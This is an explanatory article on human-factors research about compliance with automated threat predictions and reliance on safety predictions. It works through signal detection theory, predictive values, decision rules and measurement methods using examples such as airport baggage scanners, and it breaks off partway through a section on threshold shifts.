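# Compliance and reliance: how people follow AI predictions of threat and AI predictions of safety

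## Two predictions, two kinds of acceptance

Many automated systems, such as smoke detectors, cancer-screening software and cockpit alarms, sort cases into those that may involve danger and those that seem safe. Usually a person receives the output and decides what to do. In human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines, compliance means acting as a threat prediction indicates, and reliance means not acting, or not checking, because of a safe prediction. Researchers use separate terms because people do not always accept the two predictions to the same degree.

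An airport checkpoint might use software that examines the X-ray image of each bag and labels it "threat" in red or "clear" in green. At one lane, the manufacturer has set the software to flag anything faintly suspicious. Over a month, the officer there opens hundreds of flagged bags and finds mostly hair dryers and jars of jam, while no weapon turns up in a bag with a green label. The officer may well start to treat red labels as a nuisance and wave green bags through without a glance. The next lane has an older scanner that flags very little. Nearly every red label there leads to a real find, but last week somebody found a knife in a bag labeled clear. The officer at that lane opens red bags at once and keeps studying the images of the green ones. Each officer trusts one label more than the other, so neither could give a useful yes or no to the question "do you trust the scanner?"

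A similar split appears when an AI system judges whether people are lying. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, showed 373 people written statements about events such as a car accident or an operation, each with a verdict from a fictitious AI classifier. The verdicts ranged from −50 (very confident that the statement was deceptive) to +50 (very confident that it was truthful). The classifier was right 54% of the time for some participants and 89% for others. People followed the more accurate classifier more closely. But the more confident a verdict was, the further they departed from it, especially when it was "deceptive".

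Part of the confidence effect may come from the scale, since someone who prefers middling answers will always end up furthest from extreme verdicts. But the scale is symmetrical, so this cannot explain why people accepted accusations less readily. Loconte and colleagues point to people's habit of assuming honesty and to the social consequences of calling someone a liar. People would assume honesty even without an AI, which is one reason experimenters need an unaided baseline, a record of how the same people answer when they see no prediction.

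### Meyer's distinction

The terms come from the engineering researcher Joachim Meyer. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, Meyer (2001) had students perform a visual detection task that resembled controlling a production plant, with the help of a two-state warning indicator. He varied how valid the warning was and how close it was to the thing the students had to judge. The students improved over time, but they only partly adjusted their responses to the warning's validity. They kept responding to worthless warnings until the end of the experiment, and found them hardest to ignore when the display merged the warning with the other information. They also used valid warnings less well than they could have.

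In a later experiment with this kind of task, reported in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) asked 60 students to act as quality inspectors. The students had to decide from the height of a rectangle on a screen whether it represented an intact or a defective item. Defective items were taller on average, but the heights overlapped, so the students could not be certain. A small square showed red when the classification system classified the item as defective and green when it classified it as intact. As in Meyer's earlier work, the rectangle kept changing position so that students could not mark a cutoff height with a finger on the screen.

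An inspector in this position has two adjustments to make. A somewhat shorter rectangle should be enough to reject the item when the square is red, and a taller one should be required when it is green. An inspector who ignores the square uses one cutoff throughout. The two adjustments can differ in size, which is why compliance and reliance can be treated as two dimensions. In 2001 Meyer described a "possible distinction" between them in users' trust in warning systems. *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) included both responses in a general analysis of warnings, along with the task and operator factors that affect them.

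A cockpit lamp might warn of ice in the carburettor, which can stop an engine. A pilot who acts when the lamp lights up complies with it, and a pilot who gives no thought to ice while the lamp stays dark relies on it. The dark lamp is a prediction of safety, and in many real systems silence is the only form that such a prediction takes. Douer and Meyer describe the compliant operator as one who quickly turns from the current activity to the alarm and starts to respond, and reliant operators as people who give their attention to other tasks because they expect the system to alert them. Both terms apply whether or not the prediction is correct, so a pilot who responds to a false alarm has still complied.

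### Four outcomes and the rates they yield

A prediction of threat or safety can be right or wrong, so there are four possible outcomes. A threat prediction is a hit if there is a threat and a false alarm if there is none. A safe prediction is a correct rejection if there is no threat and a miss if there is one. The invented counts below are for a scanner that has examined 1,000 bags.

| | Bag holds a threat | Bag is safe | Total |
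|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner shows "threat" | 45 hits | 95 false alarms | 140 |
| Scanner shows "clear" | 5 misses | 855 correct rejections | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

All the usual measures come from these numbers.

| Measure | Meaning | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of all bags that hold a threat | 50 / 1,000 | 5% |
| Hit rate | Share of real threats that the scanner flags | 45 / 50 | 90% |
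| False-positive rate | Share of safe bags that the scanner wrongly flags | 95 / 950 | 10% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | Share of threat predictions that are right | 45 / 140 | 32% |
| Negative predictive value (NPV) | Share of safe predictions that are right | 855 / 860 | 99.4% |

The hit rate and the false-positive rate are proportions of bags with the same true state, so they come from the table's columns. The two predictive values are proportions of bags with the same label, so they come from its rows. These measures are easy to confuse. The scanner wrongly flags 10% of safe bags, but 68% of its alarms (95 of 140) are false. The officer at the checkpoint sees only the label, so the relevant figure is the PPV for a flagged bag and the NPV for a bag with a green label. The scanner classifies about 90% of all bags correctly, yet about two-thirds of its threat predictions are wrong,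 compared with fewer than 1% of its predictions of safety.

The predictive values also depend on the base rate. If half of the 1,000 bags held threats and the scanner kept its hit rate of 90% and false-positive rate of 10%, the PPV and NPV would both be 90%. In Douer and Meyer's inspection task, 40% of the items were defective. Their more accurate system flagged 87% of defective items and 13% of intact ones, which gave a PPV of 82% and an NPV of 91%.

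Comparing studies requires checking what each one counts as "positive". In threat detection, it is the threat. But *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026), a study of how well people recognise manipulated video, treats the authentic clip as the positive case. Its false-positive rate of 26.68% is therefore the share of fakes that viewers accepted as real, which would be called misses in threat detection.

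Suppose the scanner gives each bag a suspicion score. Bags with threats tend to score higher than safe bags, but the two groups overlap. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is how far apart the groups lie. In the standard model, it is the distance between their average scores, measured in standard deviations. A d′ of zero means that the scores do not distinguish threats from safe bags at all. The threshold, or criterion, is the score at which the label changes from "clear" to "threat". Lowering it produces more hits and more false alarms, while raising it produces fewer false alarms and more misses, but neither changes the sensitivity. These terms come from signal detection theory, a branch of statistics that treats the scanner and the officer looking at the X-ray image as two detectors working on the same bag, each with its own sensitivity and threshold.

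Changing the threshold alone can turn the first kind of checkpoint scanner into the second. In a 2012 conference paper, *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler built cueing systems for a laboratory version of luggage screening. Students saw a red "threat" or green "no threat" cue, then searched a blurred grid of digits for a 3. Two of the systems were equally good at separating targets from non-targets, with a d′ of 1.93. With the stricter threshold, 90% of the red cues and 75% of the green cues were correct. With the looser threshold, 75% of the red cues and 90% of the green cues were correct. Red cues therefore deserved more belief than green cues in the stricter system, and less in the looser one.

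Safety-related work usually uses the looser setting. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes a fail-safe approach, in which designers set alarm thresholds very low to miss as few critical events as possible. Most of the resulting alarms are false, and operators may start to answer them slowly or not at all, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect.

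### Commission and omission errors

Two other terms cover only the cases in which following the system leads to an error. In *Automation*, a report for NASA's Ames Research Center, the psychologist Skitka defines an omission error as failing to notice a problem because an automated aid failed to detect it. A commission error is following an automated directive or warning without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it. In a task with only two predictions, then, an omission error is reliance on a miss and a commission error is compliance with a false alarm. Her definition of a commission error is slightly wider, because it also includes following a directive to do the wrong thing about a real event.

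Both were common in Skitka's first study. Eighty students flew a simplified flight simulation in which they tracked a target, watched four gauges and pressed buttons as their aircraft passed points on a map. Some had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters told them that the aid was fallible and that the other instruments were always accurate. The aid failed to announce 6 of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. On another six occasions the aid gave a directive that the instruments contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these directives, and only one student followed none.

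The omission figure is the stronger evidence, because the unaided group shows what people would have noticed without the aid. Commission errors have no such comparison, because the unaided group received no directives to follow. Overall, students with the aid did better, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 for students without it.

### Trust is an attitude, compliance and reliance are behaviour

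The students underrated the aid, so overestimating it does not explain why they followed it. It was right 94% of the time, both in announcing events and in its directives, but on a questionnaire afterwards they put both figures at about 82% on average. Although an estimate of reliability is not quite the same as trust, the result is a reason not to infer people's trust in an aid from how much they follow it.

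Trust is an attitude towards a system, while compliance and reliance are observable behaviours. The early papers do not separate them strictly. Meyer (2001) wrote of dimensions of trust, and Wiczorek and colleagues call compliance and reliance two types of trust. In *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, Drnec, Marathe and colleagues (2016) use the two terms only for observable behaviour, without implying any particular psychological cause. Their review of earlier research supports this usage. Some users reported high trust in an automated system but chose to work by hand, and others reported low trust but used a poor system anyway, particularly when they had a lot else to do. *Comparing Psychometric and Behavioral Predictors of Compliance During Human-AI Interactions* (2023) re-examined three earlier experiments and found that a questionnaire on people's general disposition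 to trust did not accurately predict whether they followed automated advice.

Trust may still be one of the causes. In *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, Chancey and Handley link the two behaviours to trust in signals and trust in nonsignals. They propose that a system's errors affect behaviour through trust only if the user has a noticeable choice and takes some risk by depending on the system. An officer who must search every flagged bag, for example, will always comply, whether or not they trust the scanner.

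### The broad sense of "reliance"

Much current research on human-AI decision making uses "reliance" for following any AI advice. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines it as the probability that the decision-maker follows the AI's recommendation. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), which discusses when reliance is appropriate, also uses the word for accepting any kind of recommendation. This broad sense is as old as Meyer's framework. *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of how trust guides reliance on automation in general, appeared in *Human Factors* one issue before Meyer's 2004 paper. "Compliance" has a broad sense as well. The 2023 study of trust questionnaires uses it for following an automated system's advice and has no separate term for following predictions of safety.

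The broad sense of "reliance" is fine for many purposes, but it can hide the difference between following threat predictions and following safe ones, which Meyer's terms distinguish. Suppose two officers each check the 1,000 bags in the table. One opens only 70 of the 140 flagged bags and lets all 860 clear ones pass. The other opens all 140 flagged bags and also searches 70 of the clear ones. Each has followed the scanner on 930 bags, so in the broad sense both have a reliance of 93%. In Meyer's narrower terms, the first officer has 50% compliance and 100% reliance, while the second has 100% compliance and about 92% reliance. Using "reliance" only for safe predictions, and "dependence" for compliance and reliance together, preserves this distinction.

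## What a rational user would do with each prediction

An officer who opens half of the flagged bags may be opening too many or too few. The right number depends on how often flagged bags hold threats, how much time and effort a search takes, and how bad it would be to let a weapon through. Researchers use decision theory to combine these quantities into a rule, then judge whether someone's compliance or reliance is too high or too low by comparing it with that rule.

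### The decision rule

Suppose for now that the officer has only the label to go on, and must either open the bag or let it pass. In *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, Botzer, Meyer and colleagues follow Meyer's 2004 analysis and compare the expected values of the two choices. Let p be the chance that the bag holds a threat, and V the value of each outcome.

- Opening the bag is worth p × V(threat found) + (1 − p) × V(needless search).
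- Letting it pass is worth p × V(threat missed) + (1 − p) × V(safe bag passed).

The officer should open the bag if opening is worth more. Rearranging the terms gives this condition:

p / (1 − p) > [V(safe bag passed) − V(needless search)] / [V(threat found) − V(threat missed)]

The left side is the odds of a threat. The right side, K, is what the officer loses by searching a safe bag divided by what the officer loses by missing a threat. If missing a weapon is 1,000 times as bad as a needless search, K is 1/1,000, and the officer should open any bag whose odds of holding a weapon are higher than 1 to 1,000.

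After a threat prediction, p is the PPV. After a safe prediction, it is whatever the NPV leaves over.

| Label | Chance of a threat | Open the bag if |
|---|---|---|
| "Threat" | PPV | PPV / (1 − PPV) > K |
| "Clear" | 1 − NPV | (1 − NPV) / NPV > K |

For given stakes, compliance should depend only on the PPV and reliance only on the NPV. The hit rate, the false-positive rate and the base rate matter only because they determine these two values. Overall accuracy does not appear in the rule. A rational officer might open every red bag and still search the green ones, or ignore both labels. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) describes a simulation in which the user can likewise treat the two kinds of prediction separately, accepting an AI's positive readings at a low level of confidence and its negative readings only at a high one. This lets in more false alarms but avoids misses.

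The rule assumes that the stakes are the same whatever the label, which Meyer and Kuchar (2020) list as a simplifying assumption in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*. At real checkpoints, the stakes may differ. An officer who waves through a knife in a red bag will probably be blamed more than one who misses a knife in a green bag, and so has a reason to comply that is unrelated to the PPV.

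### Rare threats and the PPV

Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, give the example of an airport scanner that flags 95% of threats and clears 95% of safe bags, at an airport where 1% of bags hold a threat. They ask what the chance of a threat is when the alarm goes off. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the answer:

PPV = (hit rate × base rate) / [hit rate × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate)]

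= (0.95 × 0.01) / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 16%

Out of 10,000 bags, 100 hold threats, and the scanner flags 95 of them. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 safe bags, which makes 495 false alarms. So only 95 of its 590 alarms are right. It clears the other 9,410 bags, of which 5 hold a threat, so the NPV is about 99.95%.

Before the scan, the odds that a bag holds a threat are 1 to 99. A red label raises them to about 1 to 5, and a green label lowers them to 1 to 1,881. The officer should comply with a red label if missing a threat is more than about five times as bad as a needless search, and should rely on a green label unless missing a threat is more than 1,881 times as bad. Most people would consider a missed weapon much worse than five needless searches, so opening every red bag can be rational even though more than four in five of the alarms are false.

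If the stakes fall outside this range, the scanner cannot help the officer decide. Someone who thinks a missed threat is 5,000 times as bad as a needless search should open every bag, whatever its label.

### What moving the threshold does

The manufacturer could reduce false alarms by making the threshold stricter, but the scanner would then miss more threats. How many more depends on its sensitivity, d′. In the standard model, d′ equals z(hit rate) − z(false-positive rate), where z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations. For this scanner, d′ is 1.645 − (−1.645), or 3.29. A false-positive rate of 1% has a z of −2.33. Keeping d′ at 3.29 then requires a z of about 0.96 for the hit rate, so the scanner would detect about 83% of threats and miss 17%.

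| Per 10,000 bags, 100 with threats | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 5% | 1% |
| Hit rate | 95% | 83% |
| False alarms | 495 | 99 |
| Misses | 5 | 17 |
| PPV | 16% | 46% |
| NPV | 99.95% | 99.83% |
| Odds of a threat after "threat" | 1 to 5.2 | 1 to 1.2 |
| Odds of a threat after "clear" | 1 to 1,881 | 1 to 577 |

The stricter threshold nearly triples the PPV. The NPV falls only slightly, but the chance that a green bag holds a threat more than triples, from 0.05% to 0.17%. Without a more sensitive scanner, the manufacturer can improve one predictive value only by worsening the other.

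The stricter scanner is useless to an officer who thinks a missed weapon is 1,000 times as bad as a needless search. The odds that a green-labeled bag holds a weapon are still 1 to 577, so the officer should open the green bags as well as the red ones. With the looser scanner, the same officer can let the green bags pass. If the scanners instead looked for an equally rare but minor item, and missing one were only three times as bad as a needless search, the looser scanner would be useless because even its red labels would not justify a search. A red label from the stricter scanner would still justify one.

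Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, point out that the PPV is often low even for very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds. If only one bag in 1,000 held a threat, the stricter scanner's PPV would fall to about 8%. Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020) found that compliance depended on the PPV among professionals too, in a simulated X-ray task with 122 airport security screeners.

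The two kinds of error can also change separately, for example when a software update makes a scanner worse in only one respect. If the looser scanner's false-positive rate doubled to 10% and its hit rate stayed at 95%, the PPV would fall from 16% to about 9%, but the chance that a green-labeled bag contains a threat would barely change (5 threats in 8,915 bags instead of 5 in 9,410). If the misses doubled from 5 to 10 instead, that chance would double, but the PPV would fall only from 16% to 15%. When threats are rare, a rational user should therefore respond to extra false alarms almost entirely by complying less, and to extra misses almost entirely by relying less.

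### Always, never or in proportion

If the stakes are fixed and the officer has only the label to go on, any reason to open one red bag applies equally to the rest. The rational policy is therefore to open all of them or none, which researchers call maximising. Ellerby and Tunney, in *Probability Matching on a Simple Simulated Foraging Task*, describe a human tendency to spread choices across options instead, even when this lowers the total reward. In its extreme form, probability matching, people choose each option in proportion to how likely it is to be rewarded.

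Matching, or answering alarms at the same rate as they are true, leads to avoidable mistakes. Suppose that 75% of alarms are true and that both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Someone who answers every alarm is right 75% of the time, but someone who answers a random 75% of them is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). If 25% of alarms are true, someone who ignores them all is right 75% of the time, and someone who answers a random 25% of them is again right only 62.5% of the time.

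In *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton gave 138 undergraduates a demanding manual task and interrupted it with cockpit alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students answered alarms at a rate close to the share that were true. About 10% answered all or none.

However, the students were also doing another task, and answering an alarm may have disrupted that task more at some moments than at others. A rational student could have answered most alarms and skipped only those that came at the busiest moments. This could explain why response rates rose with the share of true alarms, but not why they came so close to that share.

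Botzer and colleagues gave 72 engineering students no second task and no evidence other than a red or green cue, whose threshold the students had set themselves. The students decided whether to manufacture or discard each product, and they followed the cue 90–95% of the time, which is far closer to maximising. They still followed red cues more often when 85% of products were faulty than when 15% were, and green cues less often. Botzer and colleagues consider this irrational because, with these probabilities and payoffs, the students should always have followed the cue. But that depends on the thresholds the students chose, since when 85% of products are faulty, a poorly placed threshold can leave a green-cued product more likely to be faulty than intact.

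Matching the search rate to the PPV is an easy mistake to make, and it would miss most of the threats because the officer does not know which flagged bags contain them. Du and colleagues conclude from their baggage example that, leaving aside the great harm of a miss, the officer needs to check only 16 of every 100 flagged bags. A random 16 would contain only two or three of the 16 threats. Matching would do much less harm after safe predictions, because an officer who matched an NPV of 99.95% would search about one in 2,000 of the bags predicted safe, which is almost the same as searching none.

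### Combining the label with the user's own evidence

Officers usually see the X-ray image as well as the label. The standard account of how they should combine the two is the contingent-criterion model, which Robinson and Sorkin proposed in 1985. In this model, the aid gives its prediction first. The user then needs less evidence from the image to report a threat after a threat prediction and more after a safe one, like the quality inspectors with their two cutoff heights.

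Formally, the user considers how likely such an image would be if the bag held a threat, and divides this by how likely it would be if the bag were safe. The result is the likelihood ratio. The user acts if it exceeds a cutoff, β. Without an aid, the best cutoff is K × (1 − base rate) / base rate. With an aid, the user replaces the base rate with the chance of a threat given the label:

β after a threat prediction = K × (1 − PPV) / PPV

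β after a safe prediction = K × NPV / (1 − NPV)

Meyer and Kuchar also give the cutoffs in terms of the aid's error rates. After a threat prediction, the cutoff is the unaided cutoff times the ratio of the false-positive rate to the hit rate. After a safe prediction, it is the unaided cutoff times the ratio of the correct-rejection rate to the miss rate (one minus the hit rate). For the looser scanner, the two ratios are 1/19 and 19.

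If missing a weapon is 1,000 times as bad as searching a bag needlessly, the unaided cutoff is about 0.1, so the officer should open a bag even if its image is several times more typical of safe bags than of bags with weapons. A green label raises the cutoff to about 1.9, so the officer should open the bag only if the image is nearly twice as typical of bags with weapons as of safe bags. A red label lowers the cutoff to about 0.005, so the officer should let the bag pass only if the image is at least about 190 times more typical of safe bags. An officer who looks carefully and occasionally lets a red-labeled bag through may therefore be complying enough.

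Meyer and Kuchar give an example in which the two adjustments differ in size. The user and the aid each have a d′ of 1, a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm, and Meyer and Kuchar's figures imply that half of all cases are threats. They measure the cutoff on a scale of evidence where zero is midway between the average safe case and the average threat. The best cutoff is −0.69 without the aid, −1.32 after an alert and 0.31 after silence. Silence has the larger effect because this aid has a low threshold, which makes its safe predictions more trustworthy (an NPV of 73%) than its alerts (a PPV of 65%).

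All of these formulas assume that the user and the aid make independent errors. Among bags that hold a threat, and separately among safe bags, how suspicious the officer finds the image must be unrelated to how suspicious the scanner rates it. This is often unrealistic. If both work from the same X-ray image, an oddly shaped hair dryer may fool them both. The label then partly repeats information the officer already has, so it deserves less weight. Elvers and Elrif (1997) varied this overlap experimentally in *The Effects of Correlation and Response Bias in Alerted Monitor Displays* by giving the person and the alarm dependent, partially independent or fully independent information.

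Meyer and Kuchar also assume that an alert does not change how well the user sees the evidence, though they mention an earlier experiment that suggests otherwise. People may look more carefully after an alert, in which case their sensitivity would differ between predictions of threat and predictions of safety.

Even under ideal conditions, combining a person with an aid often improves performance only slightly. If each has a d′ of 1, the best possible combination has a d′ of about 1.3. If the aid's d′ is 0.5, the combination reaches only about 1.08. If the aid's d′ is 2, the combination reaches 2.06, so the person adds almost nothing. Small mistakes in weighting the two can therefore make the pair perform worse than the better of them alone.

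### How far people fall short

The psychologist Jason McCarley and his collaborators have compared people's use of aids with the best possible use. In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley (2017) asked 113 people in three experiments to judge whether images of random dots were mostly blue or mostly orange. Participants did the task with an aid and, as a baseline, without one. The experimenters told them that the aid was right 93% of the time.

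Participants were right about 84% of the time alone and about 90% of the time with the aid. On average, they would have done better still by copying the aid every time.

Bartlett and McCarley then estimated the participants' cutoffs, treating orange as the signal. Given this aid and the participants' ability, the best cutoffs were −1.19 after "orange" and 1.19 after "blue". The actual cutoffs averaged −0.54 and 0.60. Participants shifted their cutoffs in the right direction both times, but only about half as far as they should have. Researchers call such shifts "sluggish", and people also shift their cutoffs too little without an aid when the base rate or the payoffs change.

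Neither colour stood for a danger, and in the experiment that awarded points, both kinds of error had the same effect on the score. The fact that people under-adjusted by similar amounts for both colours therefore cannot show whether they under-adjust more after a real prediction of threat or a real prediction of safety.

People may not shift a cutoff at all, but instead defer to the aid on some trials and ignore it on others. Someone who shifts a cutoff will override the aid mostly when their own evidence is strong, while someone who defers at random will override it just as often when unsure. Both accounts fitted Bartlett and McCarley's data about equally well. Bartlett and McCarley preferred the sluggish cutoff because the alternative required participants to differ enormously in how often they deferred. In *Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection*, Tikhomirov,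 Bartlett and colleagues (2023) tested the accounts again with easier and harder versions of a task based on numerical readings. The best fit came from a mixture, in which people switch at random between the two strategies from trial to trial.

People did worse still in a more realistic task. In *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2021), participants searched coloured X-ray images of bags for a knife, again with an aid that was right 93% of the time. Their results came closest to those of someone who defers to the aid with a probability of 50%, which was the least efficient strategy the researchers considered.

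The shortfall is largest when the aid could help most. In the quality-inspection experiment by Douer and Meyer, some students had a d′ of 1 and worked with a system whose d′ was 2.3. Their two cutoffs should have been 3.9 units apart, but the distance averaged 2.0. The students and the system together reached a d′ of 2.0, so the system would have done better alone. Students with a d′ of 2.3 who used a system with a d′ of 1 kept their cutoffs 0.7 apart, which was exactly right. *Leaving money on the table* (2025) found the same pattern among 127 participants, who fell furthest short of the best possible performance when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest.

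At the other extreme, people give worthless aids too much weight, as Meyer's 2001 experiment found. Both mistakes would follow if people adjusted too little to differences in quality between aids. Meyer and Kuchar describe an exception, an early experiment in which people listened for a sound with the help of a visual cue. They mostly gave the cue too little weight. But when it was highly valid, they seemed to pay less attention to the sound and depend on the cue, although the sound alone would still have been the better guide.

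## How experiments measure compliance and reliance

To judge whether people follow a prediction too much or too little, researchers use several measures of how much people follow it. A person can look highly compliant on one measure and doubtful on another.

### Agreement with each prediction

The simplest measure is agreement, counted separately for each prediction:

- Compliance = "threat" answers after threat predictions / all threat predictions
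- Reliance = "safe" answers after safe predictions / all safe predictions

These rates separate responses to the two predictions, but they also include answers that the AI did not change. An officer who ignores both the scanner's label and the X-ray image and passes a random 70% of bags would open 30% of the red-labeled bags and pass 70% of the green-labeled ones. That officer would have 30% compliance and 70% reliance. These figures alone could wrongly suggest that the officer trusts green labels more than red ones.

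A simple correction is to add the two rates and subtract 1:

compliance + reliance − 1

For this officer, the result is 0.3 + 0.7 − 1 = 0. Reliance is 1 minus the rate of "threat" answers after safe predictions, so subtracting 1 from the sum leaves the rate of "threat" answers after threat predictions minus the rate after safe ones. The index therefore measures how much the AI's label changes the rate of "threat" answers. Someone who always follows the AI scores 1, and someone who always does the opposite scores −1.

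The index does not show which label changed a person's behavior. Suppose two officers would each open 30% of bags without a scanner. With the scanner, the first opens 60% of red bags and 30% of green bags, and the second opens 30% of red bags and no green ones. Both score 0.3, although the first responds only to red labels and the second only to green. We need the unaided baseline of 30% to tell them apart.

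The index can also mislead when officers look at the images, because an officer who ignores the labels can still score above zero. Suppose such an officer recognises 80% of threats and wrongly suspects 20% of safe bags. If the scanner's PPV and NPV are both 90%, and its errors are unrelated to the officer's, the officer will open 74% of red bags (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) and 26% of green ones. The index is then 0.48, because the officer and the scanner both respond to real threats. To remove this overlap, an experimenter can show similar bags without labels, sort the answers by the label the scanner would have given, and calculate the index for those answers. Subtracting this from the original index leaves zero for this officer.

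Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, object to agreement as a measure for much the same reason. They define influence as a system's capacity to change a user's decision or how the user feels about it, including their confidence. In four studies of medical diagnosis with 330 clinicians, agreement with the AI reached 81%, but the highest score on their influence index was 0.27. They are on different scales, so the size of the gap means little. Clinicians and an AI that are both usually right will often agree even if neither affects the other.

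### Behaviour with and without the system

In *Defining and measuring physicians' responses to clinical reminders*, Vashitz, Meyer and colleagues (2009) included the baseline in their definitions. They studied a computer system that reminded doctors about preventive treatment for patients with cardiovascular disease. A reminder resembles a prediction of threat, and the absence of one resembles a prediction of safety. They distinguished four responses, which can be described by comparing how often doctors act with and without the system.

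| | Doctors act more often than without the system | Doctors act less often than without the system |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder appears | Compliance | Reactance |
| No reminder appears | Spillover | Reliance |

Boos, Herzog and colleagues (2022), in *A Compliance–Reactance Framework for Evaluating Human-Robot Interaction*, restate the condition for compliance as a formula:

P(action | action needed, system in use) > P(action | action needed, no system)

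Reactance reverses the inequality. Suppose doctors without the system give a certain drug to 40% of the patients who need it. If they give it to 55% of such patients when a reminder appears, compliance is 15 percentage points. If they give it to only 30% when no reminder appears, reliance is 10 points. A rise to 45% when no reminder appears would instead be spillover, which might happen if reminders about some patients made doctors think of the drug for others too.

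Under this approach, the officer who opens 30% of bags regardless of the label shows no response to it, because the baseline is also 30%. In real data, Vashitz and colleagues found evidence of compliance but not of reliance.

The formula covers only cases in which action is needed, so it does not show how people respond to false alarms. Measuring that response requires the same comparison among cases in which action is unnecessary. The cases being compared must also be otherwise alike. If a clinic introduces reminders in the same year as a new treatment guideline, a before-and-after comparison cannot separate their effects.

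Boos and colleagues count an action as compliance only if the person also noticed and understood the cue. Behaviour alone cannot establish this, since someone may act in line with a cue without noticing or understanding it. For field studies, they suggest interviewing a sample of the people involved to estimate how many noticed and understood the cue.

### Agreement split by whether the AI was right

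Some researchers count agreement with correct and incorrect predictions separately. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) had 32 students use a joystick to keep a drifting ball in place while watching a gauge that took some arithmetic to read. The students had to press a key whenever the gauge left a permitted range, such as 5,500 ± 800. One group worked unaided. The others had an automated aid that announced these failures in a synthesized voice. One aid was always right, one gave false alarms but never missed a failure, and one missed failures but never gave a false alarm.

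The second of these aids sounded 72 alarms in the main part of the experiment, and 40 were true. Students agreed with 93% of the true alarms and 35% of the false ones, or about 67% of all alarms. Someone who agreed with a random two-thirds of the alarms would have the same overall rate, but would agree with true and false alarms about equally often. Since true and false alarms sounded the same, the students must have been reading the gauge to tell them apart.

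For the same reason, the gap between 93% and 35% largely reflects how well the students read the gauge and does not measure their willingness to believe an alarm before looking. Their agreement with true alarms also includes cases where they would have found the failure themselves.

The split offers another way to deal with visible evidence. Among real threats, a researcher can compare how often people answer "threat" after threat predictions and after safe ones. The officer who ignores labels and recognises 80% of threats will answer "threat" 80% of the time after either prediction. This comparison works if the AI and the person make independent errors, which experimenters can ensure by choosing the AI's errors at random.

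### Following without cross-checking

People may agree with an alarm because they believed it, or because they checked the evidence and found that it was right. *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications* (Wiczorek and Meyer, 2016) recorded when people checked. In the experiment, 72 students searched a blurred grid of digits for a 3, with the help of a cue. The picture disappeared after one second. Students could then answer at once or press a button to see it again for three seconds, with 2 points deducted from their score. They gained 10 points for a right answer and lost 10 for a wrong one. The study measured the share of each type of cue that led to a second look.

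Students lost points for taking a second look. Turning a wrong answer into a right one was worth 20 points, so looking again raised their expected score only if it increased their chance of being right by more than 10 percentage points. A student who rarely looked again may have trusted the cue, or may have expected to learn too little from the picture to make up for the lost points.

People who don't check a cue may either follow it or contradict it, so a low rate of checking doesn't always mean a high rate of following. Suppose two students each see 100 "target" cues and look again after 40 of them. Without a second look, one student follows all of the remaining 60 cues, while the other follows 20 and contradicts 40. Wiczorek and Meyer write that a complete picture also needs the rates of direct compliance and direct reliance, meaning how often people follow each kind of cue without re-checking.

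Even these direct rates can leave out some checking, because the students had already seen the picture for a second. When the evidence is always in view, as the gauge was in the joystick experiment, people can check it without pressing anything. Dixon and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that measured attention to the underlying readings by recording eye movements.

### Response times and second tasks

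Dixon and colleagues measured compliance mainly by how quickly students responded to an alarm, since a student who doubts an alarm will read the gauge before pressing the key. Students whose aid gave false alarms took 1.69 seconds on average to respond to a true alarm, compared with 0.41 seconds for students whose aid was always right. The two groups agreed with true alarms almost equally often (93% and 96%), so comparing only agreement rates would have missed most of the difference.

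But the student may have responded slowly because they were startled or busy with the joystick. Average response time also leaves out alarms that get no response, so someone who answers a few alarms quickly and ignores the rest can look very compliant.

Reliance is harder to time because silence gives people nothing to respond to. Agreement with the aid doesn't reveal reliance either, because when the aid is silent and nothing is wrong, students leave the key alone whether they trust the aid or keep checking the gauge. Dixon and colleagues therefore measured how far the ball strayed in the joystick task, from the start of each 30-second trial until the first failure or alarm, which never came in the first five seconds. Students who relied on the silence could give the joystick their full attention, so the ball should drift less for them than for students who kept turning to the gauge.

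This measure comes closer than agreement does to what Meyer meant by reliance, which includes not checking. But it is indirect, because frequent alarms might disrupt people's concentration and make their tracking worse even if they still trusted the system when it was silent. Dixon and colleagues list this among the possible explanations of their own results. The second task must also be demanding, because if the joystick had been easy to control, students could have checked the gauge constantly without losing accuracy. Dixon and colleagues chose a continuous tracking task partly because the second-task measures in earlier experiments had been too insensitive to give clear results.

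### Shifts in the person's threshold

In the luggage-screening experiment by Wiczorek and colleagues, the measure was how far each cue moved a person's threshold. They calculated the threshold, c, from the person's own hit rate and false-positive rate:

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-positive rate)]

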